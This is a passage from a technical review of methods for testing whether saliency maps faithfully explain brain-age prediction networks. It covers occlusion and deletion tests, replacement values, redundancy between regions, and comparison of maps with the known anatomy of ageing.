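The simplest procedure is occlusion, which covers one small area at a time. *Triamese-ViT* (2024) moves a cube of 7 × 7 × 7 voxels through the brain without overlap, sets the voxels inside it to zero and maps the change in mean absolute error (MAE). *Enhancing Brain Age Prediction and Neurodegeneration Detection with Contrastive Learning* does the same at 2,197 positions on images of the brain's mechanical properties. It then enlarges the coarse grid of results by interpolation, so the published map looks more detailed than the measurements.

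Cubes cut across anatomical borders, so other studies remove whole structures. *Interpretable Brain Age Prediction Using White Matter Fiber Orientation Distributions* set each of 72 white-matter tracts to zero in 692 people. Removing the genu, the front part of the bridge between the hemispheres, changed the error most (3.99 years), followed by the isthmus further back (3.92) and a large tract into the cerebellum (3.81). When the changes were divided by tract volume, the fornix, a thin tract leading out of the hippocampus, ranked first by a wide margin. The published figures imply that the mask for the genu contained at least 20 times as many voxels as that for the right fornix. Both rankings are valid, but to test a saliency map against them, a researcher should compare the total effect with the sum of a region's saliency scores and the effect per voxel with their mean.

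In *An Uncertainty-Aware, Shareable and Transparent Neural Network Architecture for Brain-Age Modeling* (2021), Ernsting, Hahn and colleagues withheld each of 116 atlas regions in 1,986 people. Every region had a significant effect. The average brain-age gap rose for 5 regions, most strongly for the left and right putamen, and fell for 107, which leaves four regions unaccounted for. The researchers conclude that ageing is distributed over the whole brain.

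This is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because with almost 2,000 people even a tiny shift is statistically significant. The shared direction is also suspicious. In a linear model, replacing a region with its sample average raises some people's predictions and lowers others', leaving the mean unchanged. If replacing any of 107 regions shifts the mean the same way, the replacement itself may be lowering the network's predictions.

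### Change in error or change in prediction

The two studies with cubes and the one with white-matter tracts all measure the change in error, which can miss a large effect on the prediction. Suppose a network predicts 70 for a person who is 65, and occluding a region lowers the prediction to 60. The error is 5 years both before and after, so the region appears to have no influence, although occluding it moved the prediction by 10 years. Occlusion can also reduce the error, if the region had been making the prediction less accurate.

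A test of faithfulness should compare the network's prediction after a region is removed with its original prediction, not with the person's actual age. The change in error measures whether the region helps the network to be accurate.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests a whole ranking of voxels. The researcher removes the highest-scoring voxels first, perhaps 5% at a time, and records the output after each step. In classification, the output is the probability of a class, which should fall quickly if the map is good, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring voxels first, so a large area is good. Among the many variants, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first and stops at 90%, so a large area is good for deletion too.

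The area under the curve of raw output makes little sense as a score for predicted age, because the curve doesn't fall towards zero. *PhotoAgeClock*, which estimates age from photographs of the corner of the eye, plots the predicted age as more of the picture is covered and marks the age the network predicts for an entirely black image. A deletion curve for brain age likewise ends at some default age. If a person's predicted age is below that default, the curve rises, and the usual score would rank the best map as the worst.

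*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, solves this by plotting the absolute change in the output. Its score is the average over K removal steps:

score = (1/K) Σ |f(x) − f(x without the top k groups)|

A higher score means that the top-ranked inputs moved the prediction further. *GNN-VIEW* compares the curve with two controls, a random ranking and a ranking by the size of the input values. For a brain scan, the second control would rank voxels by brightness. A saliency map that scores no higher than this control is no better than brightness at identifying the voxels that affect the prediction.

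Regions that shift the prediction in opposite directions are still a problem. In the earlier example, a person's large ventricles add 5 years to the prediction and their large hippocampus subtracts 5. Replacing the ventricles with average ones lowers the prediction from 55 to 50. Replacing the hippocampus as well brings it back to 55, so the curve rises to 5 and then returns to zero, even though the map ranked both regions correctly. Running the test separately for voxels with positive scores and voxels with negative scores avoids this.

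Another family of tests removes different sets of voxels and correlates the sum of the scores in each set with the resulting change in predicted age. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) expresses ten measures of faithfulness in a common notation. Four of them belong to this family, and the other six remove or restore features in ranked order. The four correlation measures can be used for regression because the change can be a distance between two outputs, such as |y₁ − y₂|. If the scores are signed, however, the change should be signed too. In the example, the two regions' signed scores sum to zero, which matches their joint effect of zero, whereas their absolute scores would sum to 10, which does not.

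### The SaCo coefficient for regression

A deletion curve removes groups of voxels cumulatively, so it can't isolate the effect of, say, the tenth group. SaCo (salience-guided faithfulness coefficient) removes each group on its own. The original version measures the drop in a class probability. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (Chen and Nordling, 2026) adapts it to regression for a network that estimates the pulse from a video of a face.

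The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by score and divide them into K groups of equal size.
2. Replace one group at a time with the average brightness.
3. Measure how far the new output lies from the original output.
4. For every pair of groups, check whether the one with the higher mean score also had the larger effect.

Chen and Nordling's network outputs a waveform, so they average the absolute difference over time. With a single predicted age, the effect is simply |f(x) − f(x with G replaced)|. Each pair then counts in proportion to the difference between the groups' mean scores, s:

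wᵢⱼ = s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ) if Gᵢ had the larger effect, and the negative of this otherwise

F = Σ wᵢⱼ / Σ |wᵢⱼ|

F is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Suppose three groups have mean scores of 6, 3 and 1, and replacing them changes the predicted age by 4, 1 and 2 years. The two pairs that include the top group are in the right order, so their score differences, 3 and 5, count as positive. The remaining pair is reversed, so its difference of 2 counts as negative. F is therefore (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

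Chen and Nordling chose the original output as the reference so that the network's accuracy wouldn't affect the score. In 141 clips of 12 people, F did not correlate with the error in heart rate. With K = 8, the median F was between 0.84 and 0.92 for the four methods they compared. The lowest value for the best method was −0.53, in a clip where the person rubbed one eye for 6 of the 160 frames. Replacing those frames with neighbouring ones raised F to 0.76. A low score can therefore indicate a problem in the input as well as in the map.

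If a 3D brain scan with 1.5 million voxels is divided into eight groups, each group contains about 190,000 voxels, so all the spots in a typical published figure would fall into the top group. If the researcher has also set everything below the 99th percentile to zero, the other seven groups have identical scores, and the pairs among them contribute nothing to the result. The test needs the full map and either many more groups or anatomical regions instead.

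### Two regions with the same signal

Redundancy makes every one of these results harder to interpret. Suppose regions a and b both contain the same age signal, measured as a deviation from the average age, and the model averages them:

predicted deviation = (a + b) / 2

For someone whose brain looks 10 years older than average, a and b are both 10, and the model predicts a deviation of 10 years. Replacing a with its average value, zero, lowers the predicted deviation to 5 years. If the researcher instead removes a from all the scans and trains a new model, that model learns to use b alone and again predicts 10 years.

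The prediction fell to 5 because this model took half its evidence from region a. It stayed at 10 after retraining because, in these data, region b contains everything that a does. A paper could correctly report that "region a accounts for five years" based on the result without retraining, or that "region a is dispensable" based on the result with it.

Other models can make the same prediction from the same two regions. The table gives the predicted deviation for three of them.

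| Model | Intact scan | a replaced | b replaced | Both replaced | Retrained without a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a and b | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| a only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The larger of a and b | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Retraining gives the same result for all three models, so it doesn't show which region the original model used. Occlusion distinguishes the models, but it misses both regions in the third, which can use either region when the other is hidden. Gianchandani and colleagues raise this objection to occlusion maps of brain age, which don't measure the effect of hiding several regions together.

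Shapley values deal with this by averaging a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be added. In the third model, whichever region comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. *Regional Brain Aging Disparity Index* estimates Shapley values for the regions of a UK Biobank brain-age model and finds notable contributions from the thalamus, hippocampus and insula. However, the calculation covers far more combinations of missing regions, most of which do not look like real brains.

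### Why redundancy is normal in the brain

Age affects the whole brain, the two hemispheres age similarly, and general shrinkage both enlarges the ventricles and thins the cortex. In *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning*, Feng, Lipton and colleagues (2019) measured how much information different parts of the brain share by training separate networks on single parts. Their scans came from people aged 18 to 97, and guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of about 18 years.

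| Part of the brain available to the network | MAE (years) |
|---|---|
| Whole brain | 4.06 |
| Frontal lobe | 5.33 |
| Temporal lobe | 5.81 |
| Cerebellum | 6.20 |
| Parietal lobe | 6.37 |
| Occipital lobe | 7.66 |

Even a network given only the occipital lobe has less than half the error of guessing. Using the whole brain improves on the frontal lobe alone by only 1.3 years, and the improvement would be far larger if each part contained separate information. Feng and colleagues emphasise the prominence of the frontal lobe. Their result shows where a network can find information about age, but the whole-brain network may not have used the lobes in the same proportions. The frontal lobe is also the largest, which gives its network more tissue to work with.

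If occluding one hippocampus changes the predicted age only slightly, that is weak evidence against a saliency map that highlights it, because the model can still use the other hippocampus. Occluding both together is a better test, as is occluding groups of regions that vary together.

### Removing the top-ranked voxels and retraining

To test saliency maps with remove-and-retrain, a researcher computes a map for every scan, removes the highest-ranked voxels (for example, the top 10%) from the training and test scans, and trains a new network on what is left. If the maps identified the informative voxels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained after random removal. When Hooker and colleagues introduced this test, several attribution methods did little better than random rankings, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026).

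The advantage of retraining is that the new network has learned from scans with regions removed, so such scans are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But in the example with two regions, a perfectly faithful map of the model that uses only region a would fail the test, because region b still contains the whole signal. Brain-age information is so redundant that a poor result is little evidence against the map. Siegel and colleagues also used a retraining test when they masked corrected measurements, and it showed where the information lay in the scans, not what the original network had used.

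The holes can also leak information. If a map traces each person's ventricles, removing its top voxels leaves a ventricle-shaped hole, and the new network can infer the ventricles' size from it. Accuracy then stays high even though the map was right. On registered scans, removing the same voxels from everyone prevents this leak but tests only the average map.

Cost is a further obstacle. Three saliency methods, five removal levels and three seeds require 45 trained 3D networks, before any random controls.

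### What to put in place of the missing tissue

A network needs a value for every voxel, so a researcher can remove a region only by replacing its values. On a T1-weighted scan, each kind of replacement has its own side effects.

| Replacement | What it looks like | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, unscaled scan | Black, like fluid | Cortex seems to have shrunk; a ventricle hardly changes |
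| Zero, scan scaled to a mean of zero | Uniform grey | A ventricle seems to have filled with tissue |
| Average of many registered scans | Blurred anatomy of average size | Visible seams; mismatch with the rest of the brain |
| Blurred copy of the region | The same anatomy without fine detail | The size of a ventricle survives |
| Random noise | Speckle | The network may react to the speckle |
| Inpainted tissue | A realistic brain | The filling may restore the information |

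The brain-age studies commonly replace the removed region with zeros, which is a poor choice on an unscaled scan, where zero is black. Blacking out part of the cortex makes the brain look severely atrophied, so the predicted age may rise because the change itself adds evidence of old age. Blacking out a ventricle makes dark fluid only slightly darker, so the predicted age may barely change even if the network depends on ventricle size.

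Inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings, gives the most natural scans. It measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the brain. In the example with two regions, a good inpainting model uses b = 10 to fill in a = 10, so the prediction stays at 10, as it does after retraining. Replacing the region with an average one instead measures how much this network relied on it, but produces combinations that rarely occur in people, such as average ventricles in a badly shrunken brain.

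*What Pixels Are Enough?* uses both replacement by the mean and ROAD, a simple compromise that fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This works for scattered pixels, but it would produce a smooth blob across a gap as large as a ventricle.

### How much the replacement matters: breast MRI

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues measured how the choice of replacement affects the deletion test, comparing four options on a classification task. Their transformer sorted 3D breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. Two of the replacements were "black" (−10) and "white" (+10), which lie far outside the normal range because the scans had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer ignore a patch.

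The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

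With black patches, the best method beats a random ranking by only 0.009, compared with 0.176 for the best methods with attention masking. HiResCAM does worse than random with black patches. The random score for black patches is close to one third, roughly what a three-class network would get if its output no longer depended on the scan. A few black patches apparently disrupt the network wherever they are, so the test can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

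Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the removed regions. In these figures, the replacement mainly affects the order of the two best methods, which differ by less than the uncertainty. The order of the others is fairly stable. The larger danger is that a harsh replacement makes good and bad maps look equally useless. Including a random ranking of regions for comparison reveals this problem with little extra work.

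Most brain-age networks are convolutional and have no attention to mask, so a removed region has to be filled with a replacement value. The darkest value in the scan separated the methods well here, but in a brain it would represent fluid or background, with the side effects described above. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates its maps with two kinds of replacement because the scores are so sensitive to such settings. It would be sensible to use at least two for brain age as well.

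### Better localisation without better faithfulness: brain tumours

A map can move closer to the expected anatomy without explaining the network more faithfully. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example, also from classification. The team trained networks to identify three types of tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with training that also rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map changes in the same way as the image, for instance by flipping when the image is flipped.

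| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency training | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score lies inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of the total score inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole image segments (IROF) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both measures of localisation improved. Of the three tests of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that studies should report localisation and faithfulness separately. They also point out that tumour type in this dataset is partly predictable from tissue outside the tumour, so a map that highlights only the tumour may omit evidence the network used.

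The scores may be mixed because the comparison involves two differently trained networks, not just two maps of one network. If the second network stays more confident whenever part of an image is missing, its insertion and deletion scores both rise, whatever its maps look like. Both rose by 0.05 here. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and by that measure the two networks tie at 0.37. The differences are also smaller than the variation of 0.06 to 0.07 between the five splits of the data. Every network started from the same seed, so that variation does not include the effect of changing the seed.

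### Learning how much noise each voxel tolerates

Bintsi, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Voxel-level Importance Maps for Interpretable Brain Age Estimation*, avoided choosing regions in advance. They reasoned that a network should tolerate a lot of noise in voxels it doesn't need. They first trained a ResNet-18 on UK Biobank scans, using 13,750 scans in all for training and testing, and reached an error of about 2.4 years. They then froze it and trained a second network to choose a noise level for every voxel of each scan, by minimising

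(prediction for the noisy scan − actual age)² − r × log(noise level)

The first term penalises noise that worsens the prediction, and the second rewards noise everywhere. The weight r was 0.1. After noise levels were averaged over the test scans, the 10% of voxels with the lowest levels were mainly in and around the hippocampus, in the brainstem, around the ventricles and in central areas.

What this measures is easiest to see in a linear model. If a voxel has weight w and gets independent noise of standard deviation σ, its share of the expected loss is w²σ² − r log σ, which is smallest at

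σ = √(r/2) / |w|

Doubling a voxel's weight halves the tolerated noise, so the map ranks voxels by the size of their gradient. It shows how sensitive the predicted age is to each voxel, but not whether increasing the voxel's intensity would raise or lower that age.

The cerebral cortex was largely missing from the map. Bintsi and colleagues suggest that their volunteers, aged 44 to 73, were too young to show much cortical change and that nonlinear registration had removed some of it. Another possible reason is that the method adds independent noise, which cancels out when a network averages over many voxels, so the network can still detect a broad pattern of thinning when the noise is heavy.

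The noise was also strong, with a standard deviation of 1 to 5 in scans whose own standard deviation was 1. Even the most protected voxels therefore got noise as large as the normal variation in the image, which made the noisy images unlike any real scan. Because the loss is measured against the person's actual age, noise that happens to correct the network's mistakes counts as harmless.

Bintsi and colleagues didn't compare their map with gradient maps, which they considered unsuitable for regression. SmoothGrad, a gradient method, later succeeded on brain measurements of known location, which is evidence against that view. Comparing their map with SmoothGrad would have been informative, since both methods measure sensitivity under noise.

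### Comparing a saliency ranking with the effects of ablation

Occlusion is well established in brain-age research. Besides the studies above, *Deep learning-based brain age prediction in normal aging and dementia* (2022) used it on structural MRI and on PET scans of glucose use, and found patterns that differed with age and type of scan. Fang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *The Vital Role of Central Executive Network in Brain Age*, applied "computational lesions" to whole brain networks in a model trained on grey-matter volumes. But these studies mostly use ablation to produce their own maps. Few test whether a saliency map ranks regions in the order of their ablation effects, which is the comparison relevant to faithfulness. *Triamese-ViT* sets its occlusion maps beside the network's attention maps, and Feng and colleagues show activation maps beside their results for single lobes, but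 neither study formally compares the ablation ranking with that of a standard saliency method.

This comparison takes little compute because it doesn't require training a new network. With 100 atlas regions and 200 people, it takes 20,000 passes through the network for each kind of replacement. The main difficulty is choosing an ablation that measures the same quantity as the map.

For a contribution map, the replacement for a region should come from the baseline used to compute the map. In the earlier linear example, this person's hippocampus is half a millilitre smaller than the average one. Replacing it with the average one lowers the predicted age by exactly 5 years, which is its contribution in the map. In a real network, the change in predicted age will differ from the contribution, but the two should be correlated, and replacing a region should lower the predicted age if its contribution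 is positive and raise it if negative. A map computed against an all-zero scan can fail this test merely because the researcher replaced regions with average tissue.

A sensitivity map describes how the prediction responds to small changes in the image, so it should be tested with small changes. In the same example, replacing either structure with an average one changes the predicted age by 5 years, although their gradients differ twentyfold. Replacing whole regions would therefore make a correct gradient or SmoothGrad map look wrong. A fairer test is to shift a region's brightness slightly in the direction of the gradient and check whether the predicted age changes by the amount expected from the gradient.

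The test should also check whether the saliency ranking predicts ablation effects better than simple alternatives, such as ranking regions by size, average brightness or edge-filter output. Large regions tend to have both high total saliency scores and large ablation effects, so a correlation between the two may reflect only region size. Repeating the comparison with left and right structures replaced together would show how much redundancy between them had masked their effects.

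## Comparing the map with the known anatomy of ageing

To check a saliency map, brain-age researchers often rank brain regions by saliency and see whether the top regions are ones known to change with age. This requires only an atlas and the published literature. Few studies test the map by ablating regions or training control networks. Comparing the map with known anatomy measures plausibility, so a good match is evidence of faithfulness only if an unfaithful map would probably have matched less well.

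### How the brain changes with age

The ventricles widen with age as the tissue around them shrinks. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that followed people over time, in which the lateral ventricles grew by an average of 4.4% a year. The cortex becomes thinner, with fairly steady decline in parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, and the hippocampus and other deep structures lose volume. In the white matter, lesions accumulate and fibre tracts become less orderly, which lowers fractional anisotropy, a diffusion-MRI measure of how strongly the movement of water follows one direction. Perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels, become more extensive.

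Studies differ on whether some brain structures change with age. Hofmann and colleagues (2022) cite volume studies that found no age-related change in the putamen or the primary visual cortex. But Siegel and colleagues included the putamen among the 17 ageing regions they took from the literature to judge their maps. Whether a map that highlights the putamen counts as correct therefore depends on which studies it is compared with.

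### What the maps have highlighted

In *From a deep learning model back to the brain*, Levakov, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020) used scans from 10,176 people to predict age, with an average error of 3.07 years. Maps for individual people were noisy, so they combined SmoothGrad maps across people, kept the top 1% of voxels and looked for clusters of more than 100 voxels. Most of the saliency lay in the ventricles and the cisterns (fluid-filled spaces between the brain and the skull).

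In 2022, Hofmann and colleagues applied LRP to networks trained on MRI scans of 2,016 people aged 18 to 82 from Leipzig. The highest scores were in and around the ventricles and along the brain's outer border. White matter scored low, except for lesions on FLAIR scans.

They also tested in 402 people whether each voxel's average absolute score in the T1 maps differed from zero. Nearly the whole brain passed, and they concluded that the networks integrate information from all of it. But absolute values are never negative, so even a map of pure noise would have averages above zero and pass almost everywhere.

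The networks they trained on single parts of the brain are better evidence that information about age is widespread. With T1 scans, the average error was 4.64 years for the cortex alone, 4.53 for subcortical structures and 5.27 for the cerebellum, compared with 4.11 for the whole brain. As with Feng and colleagues' single-lobe networks, these results don't show how much the whole-brain networks relied on each part.

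Besides the ventricles, the LRP and DeepLift maps by Taylor and colleagues both highlighted the hippocampus, the thalamus, the caudate and the transverse temporal gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex. The researchers suggest that the auditory cortex scored high because it degrades with age. The optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, also scored high, and they suggest that this is because it is small and its score includes spillover from the cistern next to it. Both explanations are reasonable, but they rest on prior knowledge of the regions, not on the maps.

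### Correlating saliency with measured anatomy

In the 2025 study, Hofmann and colleagues replaced visual comparison with measurements. They were concerned that researchers notice the parts of a map that fit their expectations, so they reported results for the whole brain. In 1,855 people, they added up the LRP scores within each region and correlated the total with the region's volume or thickness. They expected negative correlations for tissue, which shrinks with age, and positive ones for fluid spaces, which grow, because positive scores raise the predicted age. For white matter, they used fractional anisotropy in 1,872 people.

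The table gives the results for the maps of T1 scans. The averages include only the regions with a significant correlation in the expected direction.

| Measurement | Regions with the expected correlation | Average r | Strongest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of ventricles and other fluid spaces | 5 | 0.44 | 0.69 (right lateral ventricle) |
| Volume of deep structures, brain stem and cerebellum | 19 | −0.28 | −0.52 (left cerebellar grey matter) |
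| Cortical volume | 44 of 68 | −0.22 | −0.40 (left inferior temporal gyrus) |
| Cortical thickness | 42 of 68 | −0.20 | −0.44 (right inferior parietal area) |
| Fractional anisotropy | 29 of 48 | −0.15 | −0.31 (right tapetum, a fibre tract beside the ventricle) |

The result for the cerebellum was unexpected because earlier research had found that its volume is less closely related to age than the volume of the hippocampus or nucleus accumbens. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have underestimated the cerebellum's role in ageing, or that the software measures its volume poorly. Poor measurement could explain the weak relationship in earlier studies, but it doesn't easily explain the correlation of −0.52 here, because these volumes came from the same kind of software and measurement error normally weakens a correlation.

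The extent of perivascular spaces correlated with age at 0.40, but in the T1 maps these spaces scored no higher than the brain's average. LRP gives black fluid no score, so the team also included a margin of one or two voxels around each space, but the scores were still no higher than average. Near the basal ganglia, the scores with this margin were below average (t = −5.98 for two voxels), although the team's one-sided test could only detect scores above average. In the FLAIR maps, perivascular spaces scored above the brain's average, but not above the average of all voxels with positive scores.

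Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the networks didn't consistently use perivascular spaces. This result is useful because it shows that the analysis doesn't automatically confirm every feature that changes with age. The networks may still have used these spaces, and LRP may have missed them because they are so small.

### How age alone can produce such correlations

Hofmann and colleagues computed the correlations across a wide age range and did not adjust them for age. As in their ring simulation, each person's scores add up to roughly the predicted age minus the sample's average age, here 57.3. If a useless map spread this total evenly over the brain, an 80-year-old would have positive scores everywhere and a 25-year-old negative ones. Since older people have larger ventricles and less tissue, the scores would correlate positively with the volume of every fluid space and negatively with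 that of every shrinking structure, which are the same signs as in the table.

If two quantities are related only through their linear relationship with age, their correlation is the product of their correlations with age. For example, if a ventricle's volume correlated with age at 0.75 and its total score at 0.90 (both invented figures), the volume and the score would correlate at 0.68. A correlation close to 0.69 could therefore arise without any specific link between the score and the ventricle.

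Adding up the scores may strengthen the result for the ventricles. Older people mostly have positive scores, and their ventricles vary most in size. A larger ventricle contains more voxels and has a larger border, so its total score can rise with its volume even if the score per voxel stays the same.

The real maps were less uniform than the useless one. Four cortical regions had positive correlations between score and volume, and the cerebellum ranked higher than its known relationship with age would predict. Adjusting for age would show how much of each correlation is specific to the region. Another check is to correlate each region's score with the volumes of other regions. If the ventricles' score tracks hippocampal volume as closely as it tracks ventricular volume, it isn't a measure of ventricle size.

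Alongside their maps, Juglan and colleagues correlated the networks' predicted ages with 139 regional grey-matter volumes from UK Biobank. An accurate predicted age will correlate with any volume that changes with age, whether or not the network measures that region, so this analysis can't validate the maps either.

### Counting matches with a list of 17 regions

Siegel and colleagues measured the overlap between saliency maps and the known anatomy of ageing. They trained brain-age networks on 27,513 healthy people from three random starts and computed maps for 1,172 others. They then divided each brain into 191 regions and, as in their other tests, scored each region by the 99th percentile of its map values, because an average could hide a small hotspot in a large region. They kept only the higher score from each left-right pair, which left 101 regions. The overlap is the share of a person's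 top 17 regions that also appear among 17 regions listed in a 2011 study by Walhovd and colleagues, which compared age-related volume differences across several samples.

The list contains the cerebral cortex and white matter, the cerebellar cortex and white matter, the lateral, inferior lateral, third and fourth ventricles, other cerebrospinal fluid and the brain stem. The other seven entries are deep grey-matter structures: the thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum, hippocampus, amygdala and nucleus accumbens.

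Siegel and colleagues describe SmoothGrad's overlap as high, but the rescaled values in their main figure don't show whether any method beat chance. They give the actual scores in a separate data file.

A random ranking would have an average overlap of 17/101, or 0.17, which is about three regions out of 17. This is very easy to beat, because the list includes nearly all the large structures. The atlas for the cortex divides each hemisphere into 74 patches, none of which is on the list. Only 27 of the 101 regions are not single patches of cortex, and 17 of those are on the list. The table shows the average overlap for three rankings that use no information about age.

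| Ranking | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| All 101 regions in random order | 0.17 |
| The four ventricles, other fluid and brain stem first, then the rest in random order | 0.43 |
| The 27 regions that aren't single patches of cortex first, in random order | 0.63 |

An overlap of 0.6 would seem high next to 0.17, but a method could reach it just by favouring structures outside the cortical patches. The second ranking is a realistic concern because LRP's suspected bias towards the borders of the ventricles and brain stem would raise its score in this comparison.

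The list can also penalise a good map. If a network relies on thinning in one frontal gyrus and the map highlights that gyrus, the highlighted patch itself doesn't count as a match. Siegel and colleagues call this part of their work a plausibility check and not ground truth. They base their case for SmoothGrad mainly on the brain measurements whose locations are known.

### The argument from agreement

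The best argument for anatomical comparison is that several studies found high saliency scores at the ventricles, which would be unlikely if the scores were arbitrary. Levakov, Hofmann, Taylor and their colleagues all found this, using different scans, networks and saliency methods. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce found the same with two published networks in several cohorts. *Analysis and visualization of the effect of multiple sclerosis* shows high scores at the lateral ventricles in maps of two healthy people and two patients. Direct measurements of volume confirm that the ventricles grow with age.

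This is good evidence against arbitrary scores, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the methods share. The value of a match depends on how often an unfaithful map would also match. Suppose half of all maps are faithful, and 90% of the faithful ones highlight the ventricles. If only 10% of unfaithful maps do so, a map that highlights the ventricles has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90% chance of being faithful. If 80% of unfaithful maps do so, the chance is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

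The percentages are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth for ventricles, because the border between fluid and tissue is one of the sharpest edges in a skull-stripped T1 scan. The outer border of the brain is another, and it was the other high-scoring area in the 2022 maps by Hofmann and colleagues. In their 2025 study, they acknowledged that even untrained networks can respond to strong contrasts, and they used group statistics to average out such noise. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it would not remove a response to the edges of the ventricles, which are sharp in everyone.

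*Optimal Method for Fetal Brain Age Prediction Using Multiplanar Slices* reports that the ventricles and the cortex had the highest scores in a network that estimates gestational age. Maps of old brains highlight the same structures, even though old brains are shrinking and fetal brains are growing. The fetal maps may be faithful, because both structures change during pregnancy, but a method that gives borders high scores would also highlight them in both age groups.

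Published maps also agree with each other less than a selection of ventricle maps suggests. *Enhancing brain age estimation with structural MRI* used Grad-CAM on T1 scans and found that the network emphasised white matter, which scored low in the 2022 LRP maps. In *Metabolic inflammation, brain age and cognitive functioning*, maps based on Shapley values emphasised white matter, deep nuclei and the cingulate cortex. Almost every part of the brain, including white matter, changes with age, so all these maps are plausible and the literature can support almost any other.

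### When a faithful map looks wrong

A faithful map can also fail an anatomical comparison. *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis* reports high scores in the fat behind the eyes for a network trained on T1 scans. The network may use this fat, since tissue outside the brain can also change with age. A comparison restricted to brain regions would ignore these scores, and one covering the whole head would count them as errors, so neither would show whether the network uses the fat.

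The table shows the likely results for two networks, one that uses the ventricles and one that uses a shortcut such as differences between scanners.

| What the network uses | Faithful map | Map that follows sharp edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricles | Matches the anatomy | Matches the anatomy |
| A shortcut | Doesn't match | Matches the anatomy |

The map that follows edges matches the known anatomy at least as well as the faithful map in both cases, and better for the network with the shortcut, where a warning is most needed. Suppressor variables can also make a faithful map look wrong, because a network may rely on tissue that doesn't itself change with age.

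Researchers often hope that saliency maps will reveal unknown effects of ageing, but comparison with known anatomy can't validate an effect that nobody has documented yet. Hofmann and colleagues' 2022 maps highlighted the putamen and visual cortex. They argued that networks can use shape and tissue structure as well as volume, so the networks may detect changes that volume studies miss. In 2025, they found unexpected positive correlations in a few frontal and temporal regions and suggested that errors in outlining the cortex might explain them. They treated the unexpected result for the cerebellum as a lead for further research.

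Each of these explanations is reasonable, and the positive correlations were weak (about 0.1). But if a match is taken to confirm the map and a mismatch is explained as either a measurement error or a discovery, no result can count against the map. Resolving such cases takes evidence other than the map. The network trained on the cerebellum alone shows that this region contains information about age. Ablating the cerebellum would test whether a whole-brain network uses that information.

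### Controls that make the comparison informative

The comparison becomes much more useful if researchers also apply it to maps that can't contain information about ageing. These control maps need the same smoothing, cut-off, regions and reference list as the real map. The score can then measure how far the real map exceeds the control:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − control overlap) / (1 − control overlap)

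A map with an overlap of 0.70 has an adjusted value of 0.64 against a random ranking with an overlap of 0.17, but only 0.19 against a control with an overlap of 0.63. An adjusted value near zero means that the match with anatomy is no evidence that the map is faithful, though it doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful.

The most direct control is a saliency map from an untrained network with the same architecture. This map reflects the scan, the saliency method and the network's design, but nothing learned from people's ages. Averaging maps over several random initialisations prevents one unusual set of weights from determining the result.

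Applying an edge filter to the scan shows how much of the match comes from contrast alone. This comparison is worth including because such a filter behaved much like the saliency methods in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment. The filter can also be used to test the correlations with measured anatomy. If its total output in the ventricles correlates with their volume as strongly as the absolute LRP scores do, the LRP result can be explained without the network.

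Comparing the brain-age map with one from a network trained on another target tests whether the map is specific to age. Like retraining on shuffled ages, this control can catch biases that an untrained network misses. The target should depend on a small region that isn't on the ageing list. Siegel and colleagues already have suitable networks, such as the one that predicts the corrected thickness of the short insular gyrus. A faithful map for that network should rank the insula and its neighbours highest and overlap little with the ageing list. If it overlaps with the list nearly as much as the brain-age map does, the method probably favours the listed structures whatever the network predicts. Sex is less suitable because it is related to the size of many brain structures, so a map similar to the brain-age map could be faithful.

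Researchers can also make the reference list a stricter test. If it names most large structures, any map that avoids small patches of cortex will score well. Researchers could instead pair regions of similar size and contrast, one that changes strongly with age and one that changes little, and count how often the map ranks the strongly changing region higher. A map that follows only size or contrast would then be right about half the time.

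## Averaging maps over people and comparing subgroups

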